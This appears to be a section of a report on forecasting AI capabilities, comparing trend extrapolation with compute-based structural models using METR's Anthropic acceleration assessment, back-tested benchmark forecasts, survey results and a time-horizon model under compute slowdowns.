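Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*. Nobody has shown that a point on an AI index always represents the same amount of capability, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. In the ECI, the spacing between models depends on the assumption that test scores follow an S-shaped curve. A different curve could keep every model in the same order but turn an acceleration into steady growth. This makes the shape of the trend less certain, though it matters less for forecasts that only predict next year's scores on the same tests.

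### When the trend bends

Anthropic provides a recent test of both methods. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. An index of benchmark results that Anthropic uses showed 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

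METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Extending the older trend would have missed the change, and so would modelling the chain from chips to scores with a fixed rate of algorithmic progress, because the chain's inputs did not speed up. Only models in which AI feeds back into research allow for such a change, and their users did not foresee its timing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi puts the speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

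Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result includes unreleased models, so a trend fitted to public models would show the change later. Forecasters reacted despite these limits. In the spring, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028, but he now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

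### Forecasts checked against results

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared one-step and two-step forecasts by back-testing six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. One-step methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Two-step methods first predicted either a weighted average of many test scores or an Elo rating, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers to another model's, and then converted that into the benchmark score.

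For their own forecasts, they left out compute, extrapolating Elo from release date and then converting it to a benchmark score. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, an error of 0.46 log-odds. The forecast was too high, although they had warned that it might be too low because it ignored the growing use of compute at answer time.

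People forecast scores on the same benchmark about as accurately. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.55 log-odds too high |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.03 too low |
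| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.57 too low |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.03 too low |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 points too low |

The typical error on the four percentage benchmarks was 0.65 log-odds, about a third of the professional forecasters' one-year miss on MATH in 2022. Epoch AI thinks the large Cybench error arose partly because respondents did not extend the benchmark's existing trend. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, and a group that expected slower progress might have made larger errors. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy on next year's benchmarks is weak evidence of who is right about when such machines will arrive.

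Forecasts of economic effects did worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion.

The scenario *AI 2027*, whose compute supplement was nearly right about chips but overestimated the largest run, also predicted capability. In the summer of 2025, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's results in *tdko's Shortform*, including an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Commenters pointed out that one of the scenario's curves reached four hours by the end of the year, and that the best SWE-Bench score was 75%, below the 85% the scenario called for.

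When the scenario's makers scored its 2025 predictions in early 2026, they estimated that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaging over categories. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the higher figure suggests that these were closer than the rest. The makers said that most of their uncertainty about dates came from how much capability a given amount of compute would produce. Ten months later, thezvi judged that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario. The two assessments use different measures, but a forecaster who had delayed every date by a constant factor in early 2026 would have moved the date for AI's contribution to research in the wrong direction.

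### A trend that depends on compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, combines the two approaches. It starts from METR's trend and adds just enough structure to show how that trend would respond to slower growth in compute.

They assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C. Efficiency improves through experiments that also use compute, E, and becomes harder to improve as it rises. After a while, A grows at a fixed multiple m of the growth rate of E. If training and experiments take constant shares of total compute, then

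growth of Y = γ(1 + m) × growth of total compute

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ must be constant, because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long with the same methods. Another study puts m at about 0.95. Together these make horizons grow 0.89 times as fast as compute, which agrees with the nearly parallel lines in OpenAI's past data.

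In the model, horizons therefore grow half as fast if compute does. Adding human researchers as a second input barely changes this result, with horizon growth falling by 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, estimating most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for how the developers had balanced model size and data. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive evidence.

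In OpenAI's spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays a one-month time horizon by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%, where more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. If γ declines as compute grows, as the levelling-off suggests, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% rises from two years to seven. Small differences in the shape of the curve therefore affect the forecast as much as the slowdown does.

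The model also gives the estimate of algorithmic progress quoted earlier, a factor of 3.5 a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. Because this estimate is derived from METR's trend, it cannot be used to check that trend independently.

Part of the forecast is already out of date. Starting from the 110-minute horizon of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days would reach a 40-hour week in late 2027. If the November reports are right, models reached it about a year earlier. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a 167-hour working month in the spring of 2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown begins, and the four-year delay would disappear.

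The model's main assumption, that compute is the bottleneck in research, is also in doubt. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research speed up progress without more compute. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI labour has begun to matter, but they do not show that it can replace compute for long.

### Which questions suit each method

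Direct extrapolation has a better record than modelling the chain for predicting the best model's score on an existing test up to about a year ahead. The typical errors in the 2025 survey and in Cotra's forecast were modest, and no compute-based forecast of the same results has done better. A forecaster should use recent growth as the central case and set the range by fitting the trend over several periods, because the published interval for any single period is too narrow.

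Over two to four years, that range becomes very wide. After three years, a horizon that doubles every 89 days would be about 130 times as long as one that started at the same length and doubled every 207 days. A structural model cannot be used to determine which rate will hold, because its largest uncertainty, algorithmic progress, is much the same unknown. But it can show that one of the causes of the trend is about to change. The leading developers' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's supply for more than a few years, and a trend line does not account for that limit. Anyone extending the trend past about 2030 therefore needs a reason to expect progress to continue without the growth in compute that accompanied it.

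A forecaster needs a structural model, even a poor one, to estimate the effect of a cut in spending, a limit on chip exports or a cap on training runs. The model's estimate of how long such a change would delay a capability is more reliable than the dates it predicts, because errors that affect the scenarios with and without the change partly cancel in the difference. The cancellation is incomplete, as the vanishing four-year delay shows, so the forecaster should calculate the delay for several rates of underlying growth.

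Neither method has a good record on economic effects. Extending METR's trend overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, while extending past revenue growth understated sales by more than a third in one year. The evidence better supports extrapolating a measure of the effect itself, such as completed freelance projects or hours saved, than converting a benchmark trend. Most such series cover only a year or two, which is too short to estimate how often their growth rate changes.
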